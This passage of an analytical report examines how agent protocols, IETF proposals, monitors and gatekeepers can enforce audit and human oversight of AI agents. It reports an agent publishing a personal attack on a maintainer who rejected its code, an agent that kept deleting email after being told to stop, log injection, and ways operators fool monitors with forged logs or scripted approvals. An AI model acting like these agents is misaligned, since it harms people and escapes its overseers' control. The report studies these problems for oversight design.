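| Audit trail | Absent | Advised, no keyword and no format |
| Protecting records from changes | Absent | Absent |
| User consent | "Must" in lower case; building a consent flow recommended | Left to each server's authorization rules |
| Human review of an action | Recommended for tool calls; elicitation optional | Absent, though two waiting states can serve |
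| Central login through a firm's identity provider | Optional extension | Left to each operator |

### Kang and Diponegoro's scores

Kang and Diponegoro reached a harsher conclusion in June 2026, when they graded five agent protocols on whether a community of agents could use them to govern itself and found that none came close. They derived six requirements from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and business regulation: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, human escalation and audit.

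The last two requirements concern oversight. For human escalation, a protocol has to define the conditions for sending a decision to a human authority and the mechanism for doing so. For audit, it has to produce tamper-evident logs that let someone reconstruct the decision step by step. Kang and Diponegoro read each specification and gave two points if it defined everything in the requirement, one if it covered a part, and none if it had nothing relevant. They graded only what the specification itself contains, not what developers could build on top of it.

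| Protocol | Human escalation (of 2) | Audit (of 2) | All six requirements (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol, for routing messages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ERC-8004, for agent registries on a blockchain | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The totals are of little use for judging the pump purchase, because a third of the available points are for voting and preserving dissent, and firm A does not need its purchasing agent to hold a vote.

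The zeros for human escalation look too strict, even by the paper's own rules. Kang and Diponegoro dismiss elicitation as asking a user for input, but a server that stops to ask "Delete 3 files?" is sending a decision to a person. MCP supplies the mechanism for escalation but not the conditions for it. That meets half of the definition and should earn "partial". They don't discuss A2A's waiting states at all. The case for giving these a point is weaker because a program can answer them, although a program can also answer an elicitation request. With one point each for human escalation, MCP and A2A would each score 2 out of 12. The finding that neither fully supports human escalation would still hold.

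MCP's single point for audit, by contrast, is hard to defend. Kang and Diponegoro awarded it because MCP sessions keep track of the connection and tool calls return structured responses with metadata. They graded the November 2025 version, and the July release removed sessions. The structured responses remain, but A2A has a close equivalent in its tasks, which each have an ID, a state and a history, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A got no points for these or for the Traceability extension. Consistent grading would give one point to both protocols or to neither.

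Some of the paper's history is also wrong. It dates Google's donation of A2A to the Linux Foundation to 2026, but the donation happened in June 2025. It also grades the Agent Communication Protocol as a separate standard, although IBM had merged it into A2A ten months earlier. Kang and Diponegoro argue that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A although the protocol had been public for more than six months. It had been public for fourteen months, so if they are right about the extensions, the gap had lasted longer than they thought.

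Kang and Diponegoro's most useful distinction is between gaps that an extension could fill and gaps that need a new layer. A2A's extensions can add new data, methods and task states, so a developer could define a state called "waiting for human approval" without changing the core protocol. They expected such additions to narrow the gap within six to twelve months.

### The auditing proposal at the IETF

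Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz have proposed that the IETF write a common format for audit records that covers MCP, A2A and later protocols. On 19 May 2026, they announced their draft architecture for auditing agents and a charter for a working group named AUDIT.

The charter text divides the interactions an auditor needs to see into user-facing ones, such as prompts, conversations and approvals, and system-facing ones, such as tool calls and delegation to other agents. In the pump purchase, A has only the employee's request and the freight company has only the booking, and the charter aims to link the two across company boundaries. It also treats permission as changing while the agents work, so a record would have to show what C's agent was allowed to do at the moment it booked.

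The group would have produced an architecture, data models for audit records, extensions to existing protocols such as HTTP and the login standard OAuth, and a guide to good practice. Only the data models and the protocol extensions were to become standards. The charter explicitly excluded auditing policies and compliance rules, so even a finished AUDIT standard would have defined how C should write a record but not required C to keep one.

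To start a working group at the IETF, proponents usually request a Birds-of-a-Feather session (BoF), which IETF (2026) describes as a first community-wide discussion of a topic that may be ripe for new work. Kühlewind and Birkholz requested one three days before the deadline. The document history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) shows that the request arrived on 22 May, was revised twice the following week, and was marked "declined" on 6 July. The IETF's copy of the request names Pam Dingle of Microsoft as a third proponent.

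The refusal applied to the meeting, and the draft is still active. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a second version on 7 September, which expires on 11 March 2027. It is still an individual draft that no IETF group has adopted. They intend it to be an informational document, so publication alone would not make it a standard.

### The agentproto meeting of 23 July 2026

The IETF did grant a session to a broader proposal, Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto). According to the IETF's slides, its draft charter promised "protocol building blocks" to make AI agent applications interoperable across the internet. The proponents wanted a layer between MCP or A2A and the underlying transport to manage long exchanges that mix text, voice and files. They also wanted a framework explaining how the pieces fit together. The IETF's attendance list for the two-hour session in Vienna has 368 names.

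One of the proponents' examples closely resembles firm A's trouble stopping C. A traveller has an agent book a business trip, then says, "cancel the hotel, keep the flight." The cancellation has to pass through several parties and stop one branch of the work while the rest continues. The presenters argued that existing web transports don't handle this. A protocol that did would give A a standard way to send "stop" through B to C, though C's software would still have to carry out the instruction.

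IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a non-binding show of hands at the end of the meeting. On forming a working group with the proposed charter, 154 people were in favor and 51 were against. The second result seems to contradict the first, since 38 people said the charter's initial scope was correct and 124 said it was not. The minutes are a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent from notes, slides and the chat.

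People in the discussion objected to the scope for opposite reasons, which explains some of the contradiction. Brian Trammell wanted it limited to the minimum set of functions that agents need and other programs don't have. Stephen Farrell agreed that it could be smaller. He worried about passing complicated authorization information between firms when nobody had shown that this could be done safely, and suggested waiting for a proof of concept. Others wanted to add to it. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour altogether, and argued that the protocol should at least supply audit signals to help applications detect misuse. Pam Dingle asked for more on revocation, since sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent can no longer be reached.

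Ted Hardie proposed describing the whole project instead as passing context along as work moves between parties that don't fully trust each other. For the pumps, that context could include the 1 March deadline and that an employee at A had set it. Zaheduzzaman Sarker connected this to traceability and accountability, and noted that some of the context might have to be hidden at each boundary. For example, B may not want C to know who its customer is.

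Naveed Ihsanullah raised the hardest question for auditing when he asked whether the group would treat a lasting, identifiable owner for an agent as one of the missing pieces. The charter gave auditability as one of its motives but left identity to other IETF groups, which work on the credentials agents use while running. Those credentials expire. An auditor who examines the booking in March needs to know who was responsible for C's agent in February, and an expired token may not show that.

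Some participants also questioned whether the IETF should build any of this. Mark Nottingham asked why putting such functions into a protocol would be better than managing them in the programs at either end. Santosh Pallagatti pointed out that MCP and A2A already handle sessions and context at scale, and asked why their communities would rebuild on a new foundation. The chairs had said at the start that the group could coordinate with those projects but could not direct them. However, someone from MCP had already submitted a change to the charter, which one proponent took as a sign that MCP was willing to cooperate.

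The vote did not create a working group. Before the meeting, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page listed the effort as a BoF with no charter. Afterwards, the chairs took the results and the dispute over scope back to the mailing list. Firms that want to oversee agents now can't wait for this process to produce a standard. Of those present, 137 offered to write or review documents, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols.

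### What adopters take up

MCP has spread much faster than any of this. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) put downloads of MCP's Python and TypeScript development kits at 97 million a month by February 2026, and published servers at more than 10,000. The project's own download figure for July is much higher, but it also includes other official kits, so the two aren't directly comparable. Neither figure measures how many developers follow MCP's advice on consent.

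A few firms have given a better idea of actual use. Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, said in the July announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. Organisations can support A2A without keeping an audit trail, so the number that support it doesn't show how many keep one.

Developers can adopt required features more easily than recommended ones, because the required features come with the kit. The project updated its four main kits, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, on the day of the July release. A developer who moves to the new version can get the headers for gateways without having thought about gateways. A change to the standard now can't become final until the official test suite includes a matching scenario, and the project scores its kits with the same suite. These tests can catch a kit that leaves out a header,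 but not an operator who builds an application on a conforming kit and never shows the user a consent screen.

Even required features take time to reach every system. The project acknowledged that developers who relied on session IDs would have some work to do, and its rules require new clients to accept results from older servers. A's gateway will therefore have to handle both old and new requests for a while. For older requests, it will still have to read the body to identify the tool an agent is calling.

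Optional controls start with few supporting servers. Enterprise-Managed Authorization launched with seven, when more than 10,000 MCP servers were already public. More have probably added support since, but a firm that adopted the extension at launch and limited its agents to servers that supported it would have cut them off from nearly all public MCP servers.

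## Whether a protocol can enforce oversight in an open ecosystem

The maintainers of MCP and A2A could write much stricter rules. A future version of A2A could state that a person MUST approve every booking and that the operator MUST keep a signed record of the approval. Operator C, whose agent booked the late ship, could still ignore both rules. People use "enforce" in three senses, and whether stricter wording would achieve anything depends on which one they mean.

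- Prevention: the breach cannot happen. For example, a conforming MCP server never runs a call that lacks a protocol version, because it rejects the request.
- Detection: the breach can happen, but someone else can find out. If C rewrites a record after A has received its hash, A can spot the mismatch.
- Exclusion: an operator that breaks the rule, or can't show that it followed it, loses access to something it wants. A's gateway could reject every quote that does not name the carrier.

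A rule can sometimes be enforced by penalizing violations even when nobody can prevent them. Nobody outside C can prevent C from deleting its logs, but B can find out by asking for them, and can then hire another shipper. Changing shippers would not get the pumps to Hamburg on time, and the threat of it deters C only if B asks for the logs and C cares about losing the business.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

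*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules cannot be enforced by a monitor that watches a running system and halts it just before a breach. Firewalls, Anderson's reference monitor and A's gateway are all monitors of this kind. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the system has done so far and the step it is about to take, but not on what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

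A run of the system is a sequence of steps σ, and P(σ) means that the run follows the rule. A monitor can enforce the rule only if three conditions hold.

1. The rule judges each run by itself. A system follows the rule exactly when P(σ) is true for every run it can produce.
2. A breach is final. If a partial run τ breaks the rule, so does every run that begins with τ: ¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ).
3. Every breach shows up after a finite number of steps. If ¬P(σ), then ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] means the first i steps.

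Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. The term means only that some definite bad event, however trivial, never happens. Basin et al. (2012), who later refined the theory, reduce the conditions to two. The sequence of actions must be enough to judge whether the rule was followed, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run.

Here is how the result applies to some rules that firm A might want for its purchasing agent:

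| Rule | Can A's gateway enforce it by halting the agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No order without an earlier approval | Yes | The order itself completes the breach, so the gateway can stop it |
| Every order eventually gets a record | No | However long the record has been missing, it could still arrive |
| No order before the gateway has stored a record of it | Yes | The rule now forbids a definite event |
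| An employee answers every request within ten minutes | No | The gateway can halt the agent but not the clock |
| Nothing sent to B reveals A's budget | No | The answer depends on what the agent would have written if the budget had been different |
| No message to B after the agent has opened the budget file | Yes | Both events appear in the run |

As the table shows, A can sometimes replace a rule that its gateway cannot enforce with a stricter one that the gateway can enforce, but the stricter rule also blocks harmless behaviour. For example, an agent that may not write to B after opening the budget file cannot thank B for the quote.

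In Schneider's example from online commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service. It cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Human review has a similar limit. A monitor can hold C's booking until someone reviews it, but it cannot make anyone at C review it. A gateway that can add steps as well as halt them can do a little more, such as writing a missing record itself.

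Even for safety properties, Schneider's monitor must be able to halt the system and, like Anderson's, must observe every relevant step and be tamper-proof. Schneider suggests that in a system spread over several computers, each could run its own monitor for its own rules. That works well inside one firm, but in the pump purchase C would run the monitor for its own agent.

### The sceptical argument

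Sceptics can build a general argument on this difficulty.

1. A protocol can enforce only what another party can check in the exchange.
2. Logging and human review happen inside an operator's own system.
3. In an open ecosystem, anyone can change the software, skip the optional parts or use another channel.
4. Nobody can exclude every operator who does so.

The text of a protocol therefore cannot guarantee oversight on its own, as MCP's developers concede about their own consent rules. This conclusion follows from the four premises, but each faces a serious objection, and the objections show how much oversight is possible without a guarantee.

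### Checking what runs on another operator's computer

The exchange can carry evidence about more than the messages themselves. A signed receipt from C would prove that B's request arrived with its deadline. Attestation goes further, because it gives A evidence of which software C's computer is running. A typical check works like this:

1. A's gateway sends C's computer a random number that nobody has used before.
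2. A security chip in C's computer holds a hash of the software that the computer loaded. The chip signs this hash together with the random number, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
3. A's gateway checks the signature and compares the hash with those of the programs A accepts. The random number rules out a copy of an old answer.

If the accepted program can call a booking tool only after it has stored a record with an outside service, A would have good evidence that this restriction applied inside C. A protocol can still enforce only what another party can check, but A can now check some of what happens on C's machines.

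But the method is poorly suited to an open ecosystem. A hash is useful only if A knows what the hashed program does, and B has modified its software, so B's hash wouldn't match any program A has reviewed. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model and instruction files, which the hash may not cover. C could run the approved program on one computer and make the booking from another, unless the freight company also requires attestation.

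Attestation also shows only which code ran, so it can't show that a person paid attention. C's computer could prove that it runs a program that displays every booking and waits for a click, but the person might click without reading. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, the approval prompt worked as intended, but only 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command.

A human inspector could check things a chip can't, such as whether C's reviewers have enough time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates for claims of this kind, including how much autonomy an agent has and how it handles sensitive data. It also gives an example of how such a scheme can fail. The company TRUSTe, now TrustARC, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a badge, and one study found that the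 certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the rest.

### Moving records and reviews outside the operator

Logging and human review usually happen inside the operator's system, but they can also happen elsewhere. Many online services themselves ask for the user's approval when someone logs in from an unfamiliar device. The freight company could likewise send a code to a named person at C before confirming a large booking. C's software could not skip this step, because the freight company would not confirm the booking without the code. Chan and colleagues similarly note that any party dealing with an agent, not only its user, could use an oversight layer, their term for a system that detects when someone should step in and gives them a way to do so.

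Outsiders could also keep the records. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) contrasts closed systems, whose developers own the logs and control the agents, with open networks, in which nobody sees the whole. It argues for a shared logging system, comparable to flight recorders, that captures sequences of decisions without exposing each firm's proprietary logic. However, airlines carry flight recorders because regulators require them, and the paper does not explain what would make C connect its agent to the shared log.

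Both ideas work best for actions that reach somebody outside, such as the booking. Like two-sided receipts, they cannot cover a decision made inside C, such as the rejection of an earlier and more expensive ship. The freight company also knows C's contact person but not the employee at A, who was the one person certain to object to 8 March. Someone reading even a complete log may not be able to tell what a message meant to the agent that received it.

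### How far defaults reach

Anyone can change open software, but most people don't bother. Evidence for this comes from OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, and Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the forum, the owner installs a file with instructions for the agent to add Moltbook to its regular tasks. The agent then downloads a second file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it step by step, checking the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post.

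The study's hypothesis is that agents do what is in this loop and neglect what is in a reference document. The advice in A2A's guide is equivalent to such a document. If the hypothesis holds more widely, developers who want agents to keep audit records should build record-keeping into the standard software.

Defaults spread bad choices as efficiently as good ones. OpenClaw runs a small server, called the gateway, on the owner's computer. By default, the gateway approved new devices without asking the owner if they connected from the same computer. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) explained how a malicious website could exploit this. A script in the web page could guess the gateway's password, register itself as a trusted device and take full control of the agent without the owner seeing anything. The project released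 a fix within 24 hours, but it protected only those who installed it.

A default also binds almost no operators who are determined to avoid it, though it binds most careless ones. Wibowo and Polyzos describe downgrade attacks, in which a hostile agent persuades the other side to drop a protection by claiming to need an older or simpler message format. They consider the problem of enforcing a minimum standard during such negotiations largely unexplored. A could avoid part of this problem by having its gateway refuse the weaker format, but it would lose honest suppliers whose software is old.

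### Excluding some operators but not all

Nobody can shut every rule-breaker out of an open ecosystem, but that may not be necessary. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent does harm through its interactions, so restricting whom it can deal with also restricts the harm. They compare certificates for agents to the warnings browsers show for websites without encryption. Website owners can ignore the warnings but lose visitors if they do.

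How much partial exclusion achieves depends on what the operator wants. Suppose a share r of services refuses agents that cannot show audit records, and that each service decides independently. An operator that tries k services finds at least one that accepts it with probability

P = 1 − rᵏ

Suppose 95% of services refuse agents that don't keep records. A legitimate shipper that needs a specific freight company then has a 5% chance of being accepted, so it has a strong reason to start keeping records. A fraudster who will take any victim and tries 50 services has a 92% chance that at least one will accept. Exclusion puts the most pressure on businesses that need specific partners and the least on people who need only one unguarded target. In practice, services would block more fraudsters than this calculation suggests if they shared warnings about bad operators, and fewer if they copied one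 another's mistakes.

### The case for shared infrastructure

Chan and colleagues argue that training agents to behave well is useful but will not be enough, and that society also needs systems outside the agents. They compare this to road traffic, which relies on traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras to shape how drivers interact, as well as on driver training. They want infrastructure for agents to connect actions to the people or companies behind them, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and repair harm.

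The first job depends on identity binding, in which somebody authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent, as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver. The identity need not be public. An intermediary could hold it and release it only under set conditions, such as a legal request. In the pump purchase, A could deal with C without knowing its name, as long as someone trustworthy knew it.

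Some of these tools help even if hardly anyone else adopts them. A firm that can pause its own agent or undo the agent's actions benefits immediately. Agent IDs, however, are useless until other parties recognise them. Services could encourage adoption by offering agents a separate channel with faster responses and higher usage limits. Chan and colleagues warn that this may work only for a while, because agents will have less need of a special channel as they get better at using websites built for people.

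Operators write their own A2A agent cards, so a malicious agent can claim any skill or pose as a reputable service. Wibowo and Polyzos would prefer to have a recognised body sign each important claim. A financial adviser's card, for example, would need a credential from a financial authority. Anyone relying on the card would then have to trust the issuer instead of the agent. This is an improvement because there are fewer issuers to trust, although the TRUSTe case shows that issuers can be careless.

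Mistakes in shared infrastructure can also be hard to correct once it is widely used. Chan and colleagues cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet providers use to tell one another where to send traffic. Under the original design, anyone can claim to have a route to anyone else. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Providers have still been slow to adopt a version that can verify these claims, because switching helps only once enough others have switched. A weak audit protocol for agents could become just as hard to replace.

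Both proposals would make more behaviour checkable and refusal easier, so that a rule has some effect on operators who would otherwise ignore it, but neither refutes the sceptical argument. Chan and colleagues themselves call infrastructure a platform for policies and norms, not a complete solution.

### Five cases

The argument has very different force depending on who runs the agents.

| Case | Prevention | Detection | Exclusion |
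|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own agents | Yes, for rules a gateway can check before an action | Yes, from the company's own records | The company can shut an agent down |
| Two firms under contract | Each firm only on its own side | Receipts, and any records the contract opens to inspection | Either firm can end the contract |
| A hobbyist's self-hosted agent | Only defaults, which the hobbyist can change | Mostly what other parties happened to record | Single services can block the account |
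| A hostile operator | No | Only evidence the operator does not control | Partial, since the operator can open new accounts |
| Agents that leave the standard channel | Only where a firm controls every connection | Only if the other channel keeps records | Only after somebody notices |

The sceptical argument mostly fails within a single company, because the company can force all its agents' traffic through its own gateway. A protocol is useful as a common format, but the company enforces oversight through its authority over its own systems. Poor human review remains a problem.

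Two firms, A and B, can agree by contract on records, receipts and inspections, and each has something to lose if it breaks the agreement. But A cannot prevent a breach on B's machines, and it would depend on B to pass the same conditions on to any third party, C, and check that C meets them.

A hobbyist may have no bad intentions and not know that a standard exists. No intermediary can monitor an agent if both the agent and its model run on the hobbyist's own computer. Chan and colleagues say this of all locally run agents, but many of those use a model hosted by a company, which receives the text they send. For agents that no intermediary can monitor, Chan and colleagues suggest that the people and agents who deal with them could file incident reports, though they doubt that a report about an anonymous agent would contain enough information to investigate.

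Besides leaving out records, a hostile operator can keep a false log in perfect format, with valid signatures, and use a script to answer every approval request. Stricter rules for the log's format would not help, so the evidence has to come from somebody the operator doesn't control, such as a freight company or a bank.

A's and B's agents leave the standard channel when they start to settle details by email or in a shared document. Neither has to be hostile, since an agent may just pick the tool that works. Schneider warned in 2000 that a rule against sending messages holds only if its author has identified every way to send one. An agent that can write and run its own programs has more ways to send them. A can limit its agent to one connection, but an agent whose job involves email or the web needs those connections too, and each can carry messages to other agents.

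### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Several of these cases got a large, unplanned test in early 2026. Peter Steinberger, a well-known developer, had launched the AI agent OpenClaw in November 2025. *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a chronology in the Russian technology magazine Xakep, reports that he had AI write most of it within weeks, with little testing or regard for security. The agent runs on its owner's computer, stores its memory there, and can read email, browse the web and run commands around the clock. It uses a Claude model by default, but owners can switch to other companies' models or run one locally.

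Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum where agents post and people only watch, on 28 January 2026, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Within 72 hours, the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents.

The security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database and counted about 17,000 human owners, with an average of 88 agents each. Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and that a person could post as an "agent" with an ordinary web request. Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent was an AI. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network was largely "humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). Owners confirmed their agents by email and a post on X, but that step only linked an agent to an account and did not show who wrote its posts.

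*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) drew on a public archive, collected by outsiders, of 14,490 agents, 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. The study states that AI agents wrote all of it, but nobody could have known that, given what Wiz found. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), the files that set an agent's character and instructions stayed on the owners' private machines, where Moltbook could not read them. The archive therefore shows what an account posted, but not what its owner had told the agent to do.

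Even the public posts were unreliable evidence for a time. Wiz's researchers found that anyone on the internet could edit any post without logging in, and confirmed it by changing one. They could also read 1.5 million access keys that would have let them post as any agent, and private messages in which agents had shared passwords for outside services. Moltbook fixed the flaws within about three hours of Wiz's first message. No hash chain or outside copy protected the earlier posts, so Wiz questioned the integrity of everything on the platform from the period of exposure.

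OpenClaw's logs were also a hazard. The Hacker News reported a flaw, fixed in February, that let attackers write text into an agent's log files over the internet. OpenClaw reads its logs to troubleshoot problems, so planted text could have influenced what it did next. This is another reason to protect an audit trail from outsiders when the agent can read it.

Owners could switch off their own agents, but telling an agent to stop did not always work. TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem* reported that a safety researcher's OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. Moltbook could block accounts. It could also change the file that agents fetched every half hour by default, which gave it an informal control plane over every agent whose owner had kept that setting. The OpenClaw project could publish better software but could not make anyone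 install it.

The clearest failure of oversight happened on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used graphics library whose maintainers require a human in the loop for new code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh explaining that this person has to show that they understand the changes. In February, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code, and Shambaugh rejected it under this rule. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh personally.

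The maintainers' rule kept the agent's code out, but the agent could still publish on its own blog without anyone's permission. Controlling access to one service gave no protection against what the agent did elsewhere.

At first, nobody knew who ran the agent. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used GitHub's public activity data to show that the agent had worked almost without a break for 59 hours and had published its article attacking him about eight hours in. That pattern suggested a program working alone, but Shambaugh could not tell from it whether a person had ordered the attack.

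The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. By the operator's account, described in a follow-up post on The Shamblog, they had given the agent little supervision and had not read the article before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was already bringing matters to a person, so if a protocol had required it to ask, the operator would have given the same answer.

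The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. These estimates could only be rough because the only activity logs were GitHub's. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reported that the operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server the agent had run on. The deletion probably destroyed any private record that could have shown which explanation was correct.

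*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing such agents with hidden markers, called canaries, placed in text that an agent will read. The company that supplies the agent's model can search its traffic for the marker and find the account behind the agent. Simple markers worked almost perfectly on agents whose operators weren't trying to hide. For operators who were, the researchers designed markers that survive rewording and can't be filtered out without making the agent worse at its task. The method suits an open ecosystem because it doesn't require every agent to register in advance. But it requires a company that sees the text and agrees to search it, so it doesn't work when an operator runs an open model at home.

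OpenClaw's developers have meanwhile fixed all the flaws they could act on from an outside security review. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarised the review, which was published in September and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity. In some cases permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next. The developers also concluded that when an owner withdraws an agent's access, tasks already under way must stop. Owners who update will get better control over their own agents, but a person who wants an agent without those controls can keep the old version or remove the controls. Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society in an interview that, with open tools and open models, no central actor can impose guardrails on someone determined to misuse them.

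## How gatekeepers can make a voluntary standard binding

Nobody can make every operator keep audit records, but an operator may need them anyway to do business. The freight company, for example, could refuse any booking without a signed record of the request behind it. C could still ignore the standard, but then it couldn't book cargo there. The freight company would be acting as a gatekeeper, a party that provides a service others need and can refuse anyone who doesn't meet a condition. If enough gatekeepers set the same condition, operators that need their services would have to follow the standard even though it is voluntary.

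Browser makers, email providers and phone carriers have tried to make earlier voluntary standards binding. Website owners have relied for three decades on a standard that no gatekeeper enforces.

### Browsers and website certificates

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, first became a standard in 2013. Few websites had a reason to take part until Google's Chrome browser gave them one. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues describe in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* how Chrome introduced its requirements in stages. From early 2015, it displayed a company's verified name beside the web address only if the certificate met the logging rules. In 2016 it began requiring logging for new certificates from Symantec, which had issued some improperly. Since late July 2018, Chrome has rejected certificates issued after 30 April 2018 that lack signed promises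 from enough logs, and visitors see a full-page warning instead of the site. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* still gives the same cut-off date.

In the week ending 2 September 2018, the rule covered 42.6% of Chrome's encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those complied. The check typically took about one millisecond. Most site owners did not have to do anything, because the companies that issued their certificates did the logging. Google announced the 2015 condition in September 2013, but most of those companies waited until the month before the deadline to act.

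Most of the researchers worked at Google, but they also reported problems that enforcement caused for Chrome. Users who saw the new warning clicked past it 49% of the time, compared with 28% for certificate warnings in general. Some people on Google's help forum had switched to another browser to reach the blocked sites. A gatekeeper that acts before its competitors can therefore lose users to them.

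### Google, Yahoo and bulk email

For decades, anyone could send an email under someone else's domain name. Two voluntary standards, SPF and DKIM, address this. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that can send its mail, and with DKIM, the sender signs each message. Since February 2024, Google has required both from anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Yahoo changed its rules at the same time, and the City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* lists Yahoo and AOL accounts among those affected.

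Google tightened enforcement gradually. It first returned temporary errors on a small portion of senders' mail, then began rejecting mail in April 2024, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. Each error code identifies the failed check, so the sender knows what to fix. Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025.

According to Google figures reported in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail sells email authentication, and nobody outside Google can check the figures. An earlier, milder requirement had a similar effect. Unauthenticated messages fell by 75% when Google began to require some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail, according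 to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

These figures measure only authentication, and a spammer can sign a message as easily as a bank can. Google therefore also penalises bulk senders if recipients report more than 0.3% of their messages as spam.

### Phone carriers and false signatures

Scammers often make their calls appear to come from a bank's number. Under STIR/SHAKEN, a US system for authenticating calls, the carrier that puts a call onto the network signs the caller's number and attaches a grade showing how much it can vouch for. Grade A means the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but has not verified that right, and grade C means it can vouch for neither the customer nor the number. The receiving carrier checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether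 to block or label the call.

Here the condition is backed by law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the system under the TRACED Act of 2019, and carriers have been deploying it for about five years. Carriers may accept calls only from providers listed in an FCC database. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 providers from this database and then more than 1,200 others. Other providers had two business days to stop accepting calls directly from the second group. TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* estimates that the two removals covered 13.7% of all listings.

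Coverage is still patchy. TransNexus, which sells software for the system, reported that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, the highest share it had recorded (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). TNS (2026) found that the seven largest carriers sign about 85% of the traffic they exchange with other carriers, while the rest sign around 20%.

A bigger problem is that many signed calls have a false grade. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposes stricter rules, cites a company's estimate that 48% of illegal calls carry grade A. In the best-known case, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave grade A to 3,978 calls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of banks, shops and healthcare providers, and more than half had grade A or B.

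The grades are somewhat informative. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of calls with grade A as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of those with grade C. But the receiving carrier can check only who signed a call, not whether the signer knew the customer, and a carrier that earns money from robocalls has a reason to lie.

### Robots.txt

Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors (crawlers) which pages to leave alone. The IETF's *RFC 9309*, the formal standard, describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and states that these rules are not a form of access authorization. No gatekeeper refuses crawlers that break the rules.

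Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested robots.txt on a busy website at their university. They changed the file's instructions every two weeks and scored each bot from 0 to 1, where 1 is full compliance. The average was 0.62 when the file set a 30-second delay between pages, 0.31 when it closed all but one section to most bots, and 0.26 when it closed the whole site. The 0.62 overstates compliance, because a slow bot can meet the delay rule without reading the file.

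Compliance varied among well-known companies. The training-data crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic scored 1 under the full ban. Apple's scored 0.04, although Apple had promised to respect such files. Some of that traffic may have come from impostors, since a bot can claim any name. Browsers that run without a screen, which scrapers often use to avoid identifying themselves, scored 0.01.

Compliance may also have worsened since then. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30%, according to Digiday. TollBit charges AI companies for access to websites, so it benefits from the problem. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* covers only Europe and one type of agent, so it does not show whether the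 rise has continued.

### What made the difference

| Standard | Who can refuse | What the check shows | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
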